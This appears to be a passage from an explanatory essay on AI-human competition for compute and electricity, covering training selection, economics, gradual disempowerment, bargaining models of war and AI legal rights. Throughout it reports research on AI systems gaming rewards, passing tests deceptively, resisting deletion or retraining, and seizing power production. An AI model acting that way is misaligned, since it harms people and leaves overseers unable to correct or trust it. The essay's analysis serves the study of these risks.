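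Hinton thinks commercial incentives also discourage companies from looking for better-behaved systems. He told Fortune that someone with stock options who wanted to reach a trillion dollars quickly would "just build a huge computer and get on with it", while someone interested in the future of humanity might try many approaches in the hope of developing better beings.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels extend this argument in a paper that Boudry quotes at length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. They argue that even if a developer selects for docility, websites may select for engagement and criminals for offensive ability. When anyone can copy and modify a model, the process looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that this is still breeding with many breeders, and that their different preferences should pull AI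 in many directions, as happened with dogs. He adds that if some of them breed harmful systems, the harm comes from human intentions.

That reply weakens the claim that AI is already evolving blindly. It is less reassuring about resources, because the company in the example has no bad intentions and still ends up with an acquisitive agent. Many breeders with different tastes could also select for the same trait if it helped with all their tasks. Boudry and Friederich say only that selfish systems are unlikely to have an advantage as long as people select for traits unrelated or opposed to selfishness. The dispute therefore depends on whether agents that take more resources also do better on the measures that customers and developers use. If they do, selecting for performance will also select for agents that take more.

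Müller and colleagues also object that farmers select animals for traits such as milk or fur colour, which do not make the animals harder to control, whereas developers select AI for intelligence. Boudry answers that chess programs now play far better than any human and are no harder to control. This is weak evidence about agents because, as *The Selfish Machine?* itself points out, a chess program has no conception of what it is or how people trained it. An agent that understood these things could behave well during tests to pass them. Boudry and Friederich object that an agent would do this only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. Unintended selection could explain it, however, and deception could then make the selfishness harder to remove.

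### Selection during training

Reinforcement learning is a form of selection in which different ways of behaving compete within one model. The model attempts a task many times, and training makes the behaviour in the attempts that earn the highest reward more common.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict how common a behaviour will become during reinforcement learning. The prediction depends on how common the behaviour is beforehand and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. The logarithm of the behaviour's odds follows a version of the *replicator equation*, which biologists use to describe competing types. The grabbers example has the same form, since multiplying the odds by 1.1 each round adds about 0.095 to their logarithm. The Beam researchers fitted one constant to a single training run and used it to predict how much each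 part of the reward would increase across 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79, where 1 would be perfect. A behaviour that is rare before reinforcement learning can therefore become common, and developers may be able to predict this.

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduced a more general framework, *Trait Selection Decomposition*, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it across several models and training methods. They aim to find out which pressures spread misaligned traits, so that developers can change the pressures themselves. For resource-grabbing, this would mean measuring whether attempts that use more than their share of compute also earn more reward.

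Researchers have so far looked more closely at a related trait, *reward-seeking*, in which a model tries to satisfy whatever grades it instead of doing the intended task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, suggests that reward-seeking may spread because following the grader earns a high reward under almost any reward function. The mathematical model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and that enough variety can make it dominant even if it starts out very rare. A habit of acquiring compute could spread for the same reason if it helped in many training environments, but it would not help in environments that gave every attempt a fixed amount of compute.

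The experiments on reward-seeking have had mixed results. Apollo Research and OpenAI took four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that another authority, such as its users, wanted something else. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Reward-seeking may therefore depend on how developers train a model, rather than follow automatically from reinforcement learning.

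Unintended selection does occur in simpler settings. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four controlled environments with small loopholes in the reward or evaluation, which language models learned to exploit instead of doing the task as intended. Standard performance monitoring can miss this, because a model that exploits a loophole appears to perform well. But developers can select for good conduct too. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models at OpenAI on realistic scenarios that rewarded beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure from testers. Selecting for restraint therefore looks feasible, provided that developers reward it.

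### Systems that copy themselves

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AI systems begin copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing time and money. They say such systems would have "gone feral", like escaped farm animals, and blind selection could make them selfish. Small experiments show how this might begin. In Tierra, a simulated world that researchers keep isolated, programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites and deception have evolved there without anyone designing them. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a newer system whose agents rewrite their own code, is closer to breeding, because people choose the tests that largely determine which agents produce offspring.

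Boudry thinks that some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, either by accident or because someone releases them deliberately. Müller and colleagues warn that trying to eliminate them could make them harder to eliminate, because the survivors would be the ones that had evaded the attempt. In the example of the grabbers, the removal rate might then fall from 15 per cent to 5 per cent, and the decline would turn into growth.

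Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. He also argues that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He acknowledges that humans wiped out several species of large animals, but those animals had no defenders as intelligent as the hunters. People facing feral AIs would have well-behaved AIs to help them, if developers had bred enough of those first.

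## What economics says about AI systems outbidding people for electricity

An AI system could leave people short of electricity without escaping human control or breaking any rule, if its owner paid more for electricity than those people could afford. Because the electricity is bought rather than seized, this version of the warning depends on prices and incomes, and hardly at all on the AI system's goals.

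### What an hour of computing is worth

When buyers want more electricity than sellers can supply, the price rises until some buyers use less. Each buyer gives up uses that are worth less to them than the new price. A family might stop using the tumble dryer at 40 cents per kilowatt-hour but keep the fridge running at $2. The most a buyer would pay for something is their *willingness to pay*, which reflects income as well as need. A poor family may need heating far more than a company needs another hour of computing, and still be outbid. Most households don't bid hour by hour, because a supplier or regulator sets their rate in advance. They would notice the competition as a larger bill.

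Chip rents give a rough idea of what data centres could pay for electricity. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, Dwarkesh Patel writes that an H100, a common Nvidia chip, should rent for over $250,000 a year if it could do the work of a human software engineer. That is 15 times the current spot price, according to the passage as quoted by Jack Clark in *Import AI 467*, which puts the current price at about $1.90 an hour. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. At a round $2 an hour, its owner therefore takes in about $1.43 per kilowatt-hour, while American households pay roughly 18 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity.

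Most of that $1.43 has to pay for things other than electricity. Suppose the chip, with its share of the server and building, costs $40,000 and lasts five years. That comes to about 91 cents an hour. If interest, staff and repairs add 50 cents, the owner has 59 cents left to buy 1.4 kilowatt-hours, and can pay at most 42 cents for each. The result is very sensitive to the rent:

| Rent per hour | Revenue per kWh | Most the owner can pay per kWh in the long run |
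|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | $1.07 | 6 cents |
| $2.00 | $1.43 | 42 cents |
| $4.00 | $2.86 | $1.85 |
| $28.50 (Patel's software engineer) | $20.36 | $19.35 |

In a sudden shortage, an owner who has already bought the chip would keep it running at prices well above 42 cents, because switching it off wouldn't bring back the $40,000. But nobody would buy another chip if they expected such prices to last. If the chip rented for $1.50, the owner could not afford even the household rate for electricity.

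The last row assumes that software engineers' pay stays the same when anyone can rent an artificial engineer, which is unlikely once there are many artificial engineers. Patel also expects high rents to be temporary, since robots should eventually make chips much more cheaply. In the nearer term, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a shortage would raise the price of the most capable models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. People might therefore be outbid for compute well before they are outbid for electricity.

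### Two populations and a fixed supply

The economist Anton Korinek has studied this competition over the long run, partly with Joseph Stiglitz. Korinek's *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus* (2018) models people and machines as two populations that use up goods to maintain themselves and grow. Both depend on things in fixed supply, such as land and energy. The title refers to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population growth tends to keep people close to the minimum they need to survive.

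Korinek and Stiglitz expect the early stages to go well for people, because machines make many goods cheaper and much of what the machines consume, such as silicon, is of little use to anyone else. But machines become better at producing things and cheaper to build, while human biology barely changes. As the number of machines grows, they bid up the prices of land and energy. The human population might then shrink without anyone starving, because people decide that they can't afford children. This outcome depends on AI systems acting as independent owners that spend their income on their own growth. If people own the machines, they receive the income, and who those owners are matters a great deal.

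Matthew Barnett applies similar reasoning to pay in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can replace human workers in every task. Barnett uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

*Y* = *A* · *L*ᵃ · *K*ᵇ · *W*ᶜ, where *a* + *b* + *c* = 1

*L* is labour, including the work of machines, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, *W* is land or any other resource that investment cannot increase, and *A* is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more unit of labour. If labour and capital both grow *n*-fold while land stays fixed, the formula implies that the wage is multiplied by *n*⁻ᶜ. For example, if *c* is 0.1, a hundredfold expansion cuts wages by about 37 per cent. Technology would have to improve by about 58 per cent to keep wages level.

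Technology might well improve that much, since AI could also do research, and Barnett thinks wages could stay high for many years after AGI arrives. But it can't improve forever, because growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Those odds are personal guesses, because the formula does not predict how quickly technology will improve or when it will stop improving.

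Before the Industrial Revolution, when wages fell too low, people died of hunger, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. If machines can replace every worker, these deaths no longer make labour scarce, and wages can fall to the cost of running a machine.

### Pay and the price of compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what that cost would mean for pay. In his model, AGI can do any job if it has enough compute. An employer will not pay a person more than the compute that would do the same work, so the wage of someone who competes directly with AI is

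wage = value of a unit of compute × units needed to replace the worker

If ten H100s at $2 an hour each could replace an accountant, the accountant would earn $20 an hour. Jobs that companies could automate but don't must pay less than the compute would cost, or companies would automate them. As compute expands, wages stop rising with the economy, and labour's share of national income approaches zero.

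However, pay need not fall in absolute terms. Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because a group of workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If their work is worth more outside the zone, they must be paid at least as much there as they would earn inside it. The proof assumes that only compute and human skill are scarce. Restrepo acknowledges that it fails when other resources are limited, because the zone has to compete for them. A village that gives up AI still needs land and electricity, and must match what a data centre would pay for them.

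Restrepo still expects the damage to be limited, since AI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land. He adds that the combined income from wages and scarce resources would rise, so people as a group would be better off. People who own no scarce resources would benefit little from this.

The wage formula also sets a minimum on how much electricity a worker can buy. Nobody runs a machine for long unless its rent covers its electricity bill, so a worker paid the same as the machine can buy at least as much electricity as it uses, whatever the price. Someone whom a single H100 could replace would earn enough in an eight-hour day for at least 11 kilowatt-hours. An average American household uses about 30 a day, so living on this amount would be difficult but perhaps manageable. If a later machine did the same job on the 20 watts of a human brain, the minimum would drop to 0.16 kilowatt-hours,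 far less than the 2.4 kilowatt-hours or so of food energy that a human body needs each day. More efficient chips would therefore lower this minimum, even though they would also reduce the electricity needed for each task.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

The usual reply to such pessimism is *comparative advantage*, the principle that people can gain from specialising even if someone else is better at everything. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) applies it to AI. Suppose that in an hour, a certain amount of compute could produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces only $200. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, they produce $2,200 together. If the AI sees the patient instead, society gains $1,000 but gives up $2,000 of engineering.

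The argument works because compute is limited and people don't need any to do their jobs. Smith thinks it still holds if AI gets cheaper, because a richer society finds more valuable uses for AI. Using AI for the least valuable tasks would still mean giving up some of those better uses.

But the example shows only that the human doctor is worth hiring. The doctor's work is worth $200, and whether that is enough to live on depends on what food and electricity cost. Suppose a worker earns $160 a day and has a household that uses 30 kilowatt-hours a day. The worker has a comparative advantage whether electricity costs 18 cents, $1.43 or $20 per kilowatt-hour. But the household's electricity takes about 3 per cent of the day's pay at 18 cents and 27 per cent at $1.43. At $20, it costs $600, nearly four times what the worker earns.

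Barnett makes the general point that nothing in the principle of comparative advantage stops wages from falling too low to buy food. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares people with horses, which still have some jobs, mostly in entertainment, but are far fewer than before the car. Steve Newman's *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* objects that the principle rests on simplifying assumptions that fail in a world of very capable AI.

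Smith largely agrees about energy. Horses lost out because they needed urban land and human care that were worth more elsewhere, and AI could likewise make energy too expensive for people. Human precedents include agribusiness, which uses most of the Colorado River's water and sometimes leaves nearby households short, and growing crops for sale, which is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. In the introduction to a 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith writes that "the danger is that it'll gobble up all the land and energy" and calls for laws to limit data centres' use of both. The optimistic argument about jobs therefore depends on someone imposing such limits, unless something else limits AI first.

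Smith thinks chips could run short before energy does, because chip factories are extremely expensive and their cost has tended to double every four years. *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026) summarizes Dwarkesh Patel's interview with the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel, who considers the power shortage solvable and expects the machines that print the most advanced chips to become the tightest limit. Only about 70 of these machines are built each year, and each gigawatt of AI computing requires about 3.5 of them. A chip shortage affects households in two opposite ways. It makes each chip more valuable, so its owner can pay more per kilowatt-hour, but it also limits how much electricity all the chips together can use.

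### More supply, more owners and reserved energy

If new power stations can supply electricity at 12 cents, competition between suppliers should eventually bring the price close to that, even if AI companies would pay $20. The Earth receives thousands of times as much energy from sunlight as people use, so physical limits are a long way off. Delay is the more immediate problem. If a company can install chips in one year but the power lines take five, households could face four years of high prices. Lower prices later would do little for a family that couldn't heat its home in the meantime.

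People can also live on income other than wages. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that full automation will probably make most people much better off even as it causes wages to collapse, because they also earn money from investments. A family that owned the $40,000 chip in the earlier example would earn higher rents, which might more than cover its higher electricity bill, while a family with no savings would have no such income to offset the bill. Smith worries that the owners of AI infrastructure could become vastly richer than everyone else, and that AI might eventually demand to own the infrastructure.

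Governments could share out the gains. In Korinek and Stiglitz's simplest model, adding a machine worker lowers existing workers' pay by exactly as much as it raises the income of those who own capital or land. A government could tax this windfall and return it to workers. Taxing land is particularly efficient because land does not disappear when its owner earns less from it. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and distributing what it earns. A fixed payment would buy less electricity as the price rose, however. At 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, $100 a month buys about 556 kilowatt-hours, but at $1.43 it buys only 70.

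Korinek and Stiglitz consider giving people permanent rights to a certain amount of energy, or an income that rises with its price. They would restrict sales of these rights to AI systems, creating what they call a human "reservation" in an economy run by AI. Without the restriction, many people might sell, since an AI could earn more from the energy and might be willing to wait longer for a return. The drawback is that people who would rather have money than electricity couldn't make the exchange. But these rights would protect people even if their work became almost worthless, which comparative advantage would not.

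### How people could lose control without a seizure

Taxing AI companies or reserving energy for people requires a willing government, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) doubt in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments would stay willing. About 60 per cent of US economic output goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies therefore need people as workers and customers, and governments need them as taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence does at least as much as elections to keep economies and governments roughly in line with what people want.

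AI could weaken the dependence in stages. Competition pushes companies to replace workers and managers with AI, as Hendrycks also expects. Households then earn less, and companies have less reason to make what households want. The government comes to rely on taxes from AI companies, which use their growing wealth to influence the rules on land, energy and AI. A government that then cut a data centre's electricity to keep household bills down would also reduce its own revenue. People could still vote for cheap electricity, but they would have less to bargain with if the government ignored them.

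Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people remain comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but control a shrinking share of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials, or because companies stop maintaining the supply chains that people rely on. Both outcomes amount to losing a say over resources, the third of the five steps in the warning. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each system do what its developers intend would not be enough to prevent either one.

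The argument is theoretical, and the historical evidence is mixed. Kulveit and colleagues point to South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments had to invest in education, and democracy followed about two generations later. Countries that rely on oil revenue are a closer comparison, since their governments depend less on taxing workers. Several of them give citizens generous benefits and little political say, as the argument predicts. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government's source of revenue doesn't determine how it treats its citizens. Institutions that people set up before losing their economic importance may survive that loss.

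*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues and of a similar account, questions the assumption that AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. Expensive electricity could interrupt that progress, because voters with rising bills might block new data centres while they still can. Kulveit and colleagues answer that people may not coordinate in time, since economic pressure also changes politics and culture. A booming economy could also hide the problem, because the people best placed to stop the process would still feel prosperous and so have the least reason to try.

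### Auctions with equal budgets

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each user the same amount of a special currency, so that wealth doesn't decide who gets shared resources. Users' AI agents would bid with it for compute, data or priority for urgent jobs. The paper, written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, takes the idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. He held that a division of resources is equal if it passes the *envy test*, meaning that nobody would trade their bundle of goods for anyone else's (*Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being*, Pomona College, 2022).

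Suppose a company and a family want the same ten hours of computing. Each hour is worth $50 to the company and $5 to the family, so in an ordinary auction the company gets all ten. Now suppose each gets 100 credits that can be spent only on these hours. The family mainly wants two hours in the evening and bids 50 credits for each. The company wants all ten and bids 10 credits for each. The family gets its two evening hours, the company gets the other eight, and neither would want to swap.

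Economists have studied repeated auctions of this kind. *Online Resource Sharing* (2025) uses credits that have no value outside the auction, so bidders try to get as much as they can out of the resource. *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction* (2026) concerns how much value is lost when everyone bids selfishly. A price of anarchy of 1.283 means that the benchmark result is at most 1.283 times as good as the actual one, a loss of at most about 22 per cent. However, the model assumes that each bidder's needs vary independently of the others', whereas electricity runs short on hot evenings because many people want air conditioning at once.

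Equal budgets would not make the contest entirely equal. Tomašev and colleagues warn that more capable agents may bid more skilfully, and they cite early evidence that stronger AI assistants negotiate better deals for their users. People without agents would need some other protection. Equal budgets also ignore differences in need, so a patient on a home ventilator would get no more credits than a neighbour who wants to heat a swimming pool. If supply is too low, everyone's equal share could be too small to live on.

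The organisers would also have to restrict the purchase of credits with ordinary money. Tomašev and colleagues allow that agents might exchange their currency for ordinary money under regulation, but if the exchange were unrestricted, a rich company could buy up the family's credits. It could also create thousands of fake users unless somebody checked identities. Even a well-run auction for compute would not change the electricity market, where the data centre's owner would still compete with households to buy power in dollars.

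## Whether AI systems and people would fight over resources or bargain

Markets and auctions work only if the participants obey the rules. An AI system strong enough to ignore them could take electricity instead of buying it, and people who expected this might try to switch it off first. But rivals who want the same thing usually don't fight over it, because fighting uses up part of what they want. The political scientist James Fearon based a model of war on this observation in 1995. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies the model to AI systems with roughly human abilities whose goals conflict with people's. He defines war as any large-scale, violent and sustained conflict, whether people face a single AI, many copies of one system or a coalition of different systems.

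### Why a deal is usually better than a fight

Suppose an AI and a group of people both want the output of the same power stations, and the whole output is worth 1 to each side. If they fought, the AI would win everything with probability 0.7, and each side would lose 0.1 through damage from the fighting. On average, the AI would end up with 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 and the people with 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If they agree instead that the AI gets 0.7 and the people get 0.3, each side is better off by 0.1. Any AI share between 0.6 and 0.8 is better for both than fighting. The width of this range, 0.2, equals the two sides' combined losses from the damage.

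Goldstein instead measures the losses from war as the fraction of the prize that war destroys. If each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of the prize, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original prize from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives each side between 0.4 and 0.6.

A peaceful deal can still be a bad one for people. Each side's share depends on its chance of winning a fight, so an AI with a 0.95 chance would reject any share below 0.85, and a deal would leave people with 0.15 or less. Bargaining can therefore prevent violence without preventing step 4 of the warning, in which human needs go unmet.

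### Disagreement about who would win

The two sides also have to agree roughly on the AI's chance of winning. If the AI puts it at 0.7 but people put it at 0.4, the AI won't accept less than 0.6 and people won't give up more than 0.5, so no deal satisfies both. With these costs, bargaining fails whenever the AI's estimate is more than 0.2 above people's.

War can also break out when neither side is overconfident, if one knows something the other doesn't. Suppose the AI knows whether its chance of winning is 0.3 or 0.7, while people consider the two equally likely and can make one final offer. Offering the AI 0.6 would satisfy it in either case and leave people with 0.4. Offering 0.2 would satisfy only a weak AI. People would then keep 0.8 if the AI is weak and get 0.2 from a war if it is strong, which averages 0.5. The lower offer is therefore better for them on average, although it leads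 to war half the time. A strong AI can't prevent this by announcing its strength, because a weak one would claim the same to get the higher offer.

Goldstein expects such failures to be more common between AI and people than between countries. Countries have often fought each other with familiar weapons and know a good deal about each other's armies, whereas nobody has fought a war against an AI. Scores on multiple-choice tests don't show how likely an AI would be to win a war, and developers have little insight into how their systems reach decisions. The systems may also use surprising strategies in situations unlike those developers tested.

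Goldstein acknowledges that uncertainty alone does not cause wars, because both sides could be uncertain in the same way. If both were too pessimistic about their chances in a war, they would accept a wider range of deals. Goldstein gives reasons to expect errors that lead to war instead. People who have only known AI as an obedient tool may be overconfident, the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same data, and either side may bluff. These are plausible guesses, but there is no record of such conflicts to check them against.

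Goldstein's proposed remedies for this problem include better tests of abilities that matter in a conflict, research into how AI systems reach decisions, and war games. In the example, a reliable test would let people offer 0.2 to a weak AI and 0.6 to a strong one. People would avoid war and keep 0.6 on average instead of 0.5.

### A rival that is growing stronger

People and an AI system may fight even if both know the odds exactly, when those odds are about to change. Suppose electricity is worth 1 in each of two periods, and whoever wins a war in the first period keeps all of it in both. Fighting costs people 0.1, and the AI would win with probability 0.3 now but 0.9 in the next period. If people fight now, they can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If they keep the peace, they get at most 1 now and may get nothing in the next period, because the AI can offer them only what they would get by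 fighting then, which is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. They therefore do better by fighting now.

Both sides would prefer a binding agreement. If the AI gave people all the electricity now and 0.4 of it later, people would get 1.4 and the AI 0.6, whereas the AI can expect only 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a war now. But once its chance of winning has risen to 0.9, the AI has no reason to keep its promise, and people know this in advance. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*. How serious it is depends on the size of the change:

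| AI's chance of winning next period | Least people can be sure of next period | Most they can get from peace | What they get by fighting now | Better choice for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 | peace |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | no difference |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | fight |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | fight |

Goldstein cites later work in which Fearon argues that rational rivals may be able to bargain through a gradual change in the balance of power. Sudden changes are more dangerous. For example, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons, which would have changed the balance of power. AI systems have improved steadily as developers used more data and compute, but they have also gained some abilities abruptly, and they might eventually speed up their own improvement. Goldstein therefore suggests limiting how quickly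 AI capabilities grow and how far AI systems can improve other AI systems.

A deal can also be unstable because it changes the balance of power between the parties. Countries have had this problem with high ground such as the Golan Heights, which gives whoever holds it a military advantage. Goldstein thinks the same could happen if people and AI systems bargained over self-improvement or an off switch, because even a compromise would make one side stronger. Compute raises a similar difficulty because an AI that receives more computing time might become a more dangerous rival, unlike a hospital that receives more electricity.

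### Keeping a conflict limited

Even after two sides start fighting, both usually do better if both hold back. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by holding back only if it expects the other to do the same.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies coordinate on such limits through *focal points*, obvious stopping places that each expects the other to recognise. Examples include a coastline, the distinction between soldiers and civilians, and the refusal to use nuclear weapons. Most of these work because both sides have something similar to lose. An AI might have no civilians or cities that people could promise to spare, and its data centres might stand inside human cities. A shared electricity grid would make restraint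 even harder, because cutting off the AI's power could also cut off a hospital's.

Some of Goldstein's remedies would create the missing symmetry. People could give AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica, or publish a list that matches each human city to a particular group of AI computers. The physicist Leo Szilard suggested a similar list for the nuclear age in 1955. Goldstein also suggests letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions, because democracies rarely fight each other.

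These remedies can conflict. Giving the AI side its own territory would set a clear border for it to respect, but would also give it a base from which to grow stronger. Goldstein suggests building AI systems with many different designs so that they find it harder to act together against people, but they would also find it harder to make a promise as a group.

### Legal rights for AI systems

Goldstein has developed one remedy in much more detail with the law professor Peter Salib. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that current law encourages conflict because it leaves AI systems with nothing to lose. A company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it at will. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent and a replacement's would overlap by 80 per cent, the company has a strong reason to replace it. A capable AI could predict this and resist. Totschnig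 (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, similarly criticises earlier writers for neglecting the possibility that an AI might try to eliminate people because it saw them as a threat to its existence.

Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with illustrative payoffs. An attack by people includes shutting the AI down or retraining it:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
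|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side attacks, attacking yields 1,000 instead of 0, and if it doesn't, attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000. In this *prisoner's dilemma*, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects its owner to delete it.

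A ban on deleting AI systems wouldn't reliably solve the problem either. People could still make the AI work for them, but the law would transfer part of their 5,000 to the AI. The AI would obey if it got more than 1,000, and people would prefer this to leaving it alone if they kept more than 3,000. A total of 5,000 can meet both conditions, but 3,999 can't, so a small change in the assumptions can make the ban useless. The AI would also have reason to doubt that the ban would last, because people would lose whatever it gained.

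Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems, like companies, should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. A contract not to go to war would be worthless, because the winner could destroy the courts, but courts can enforce small trades one by one. If each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, 1,667 trades give each side 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack would.

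This calculation gives future trades the same weight as present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that giving them less weight would generally just mean that more trades are needed, but this is true only if the reduction is very small. If each trade counts for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even endless trade adds up to only 3/0.001 = 3,000, and attacking is still better. For trade to be better, the reduction has to be below 0.06 per cent per trade. An AI that traded thousands of times a day might easily meet this condition, unless it expected the relationship to end soon.

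Salib and Goldstein concede that mutual attack also remains possible, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. If long-term trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side does better by trading only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to trade. If long-term trade is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance that the other side will trade is enough. Salib and Goldstein think granting the rights would help by signalling that people intend to cooperate. They also cite a review in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as with conflict. That evidence comes from human societies, where neither side could copy itself or do without the other's workers.

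An AI with property rights could spend its earnings on weapons or more compute. Salib and Goldstein answer that it would also have something to lose, so fines and other penalties would begin to deter it. They would make its rights conditional on not using its wealth to become more dangerous, and would not give it rights to improve itself, copy itself freely or keep its activities private. Someone would still have to enforce these conditions against an AI that was becoming richer.

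Salib and Goldstein's proposal could help keep the peace during a shortage of compute, but it is weakest during a shortage of electricity and could fail then. It relies on comparative advantage to keep people worth hiring, and they accept, as Smith does, that this may not protect people if AI runs short of energy before chips. They write that an AI limited by energy would have a strong incentive to "seize global power production for itself and let humans starve in the dark".

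### The sunlight argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that people would have anything to offer a superintelligence. His MIRI essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* disputes the claim that such an AI would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. If the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would mean giving up only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky argues that the AI wouldn't give up even that much for nothing, just as Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, doesn't give $77, about the same share of his fortune, to everyone who wants it.

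People couldn't simply buy the sunlight either. A superintelligence could probably use Earth's sunlight to produce more of what it values than people could offer in return, just as Arnault might enjoy an Oreo but wouldn't pay $77 for one he could get more cheaply elsewhere. Yudkowsky also doubts that every AI would be content with a few gigawatts. He argues that companies make more money from systems that pursue hard problems tenaciously, so if one company built an easygoing AI, another would build a more driven one.

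Yudkowsky intends this argument to apply only to AI systems that don't care about people. A system that did care would need little energy to keep people alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

One reply is that an AI might care about people a little. Billionaires give to charity, and there is only one Earth to save. If an AI valued leaving Earth alone at a billionth of everything it could otherwise have, it would gain more from doing so than it would lose in sunlight. However, an AI that cared slightly about people might do something else, such as keep a few of them in a small habitat. Sparing Earth would also mean giving up the planet's metals, not just the sunlight.

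Another reply is that if Earth's sunlight is worth so little to the AI, even a tiny risk would outweigh the benefit of taking it. If taking it carried a one-in-a-billion risk of losing everything, the AI would do better to leave Earth alone, provided that doing so was safe. People might resist, and other AI systems might stop trusting one that had destroyed its makers. Those who side with Yudkowsky answer that a sufficiently advanced AI could kill everyone before anyone could resist. Leaving people alone might also be risky, because they could build a rival. Before the AI had any collectors around the Sun, power stations on Earth would supply most of the energy within its reach.

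### Something costly to take or worth buying

Goldstein and Yudkowsky disagree less than they appear to, because they mostly discuss different AI systems. Goldstein excludes AI systems that are dramatically stronger than people, since humans don't bargain with the ants whose hills they step on. In the bargaining model, the most people can hold out for is their chance of winning plus the AI's losses from fighting. In the opening example, this was 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. People could hold out for more if they also sold the AI something it couldn't get after a war. An AI that was certain to win without losses, and needed nothing from people, would have no selfish reason to leave them anything.

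The dispute is therefore about whether people would keep anything that AI systems would do better to bargain for than seize. Seizing power stations would gain an AI less if the fighting damaged them or if they stopped working without their human crews. Human labour would be worth buying for as long as robots couldn't do the same work more cheaply. Salib and Goldstein mention a possible system that would automatically destroy valuable resources if an AI took over, like the Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" system for launching nuclear missiles. An AI would then gain less from a takeover, unless it could disable the system first. The system could also destroy power stations that people need, perhaps because of a false alarm.

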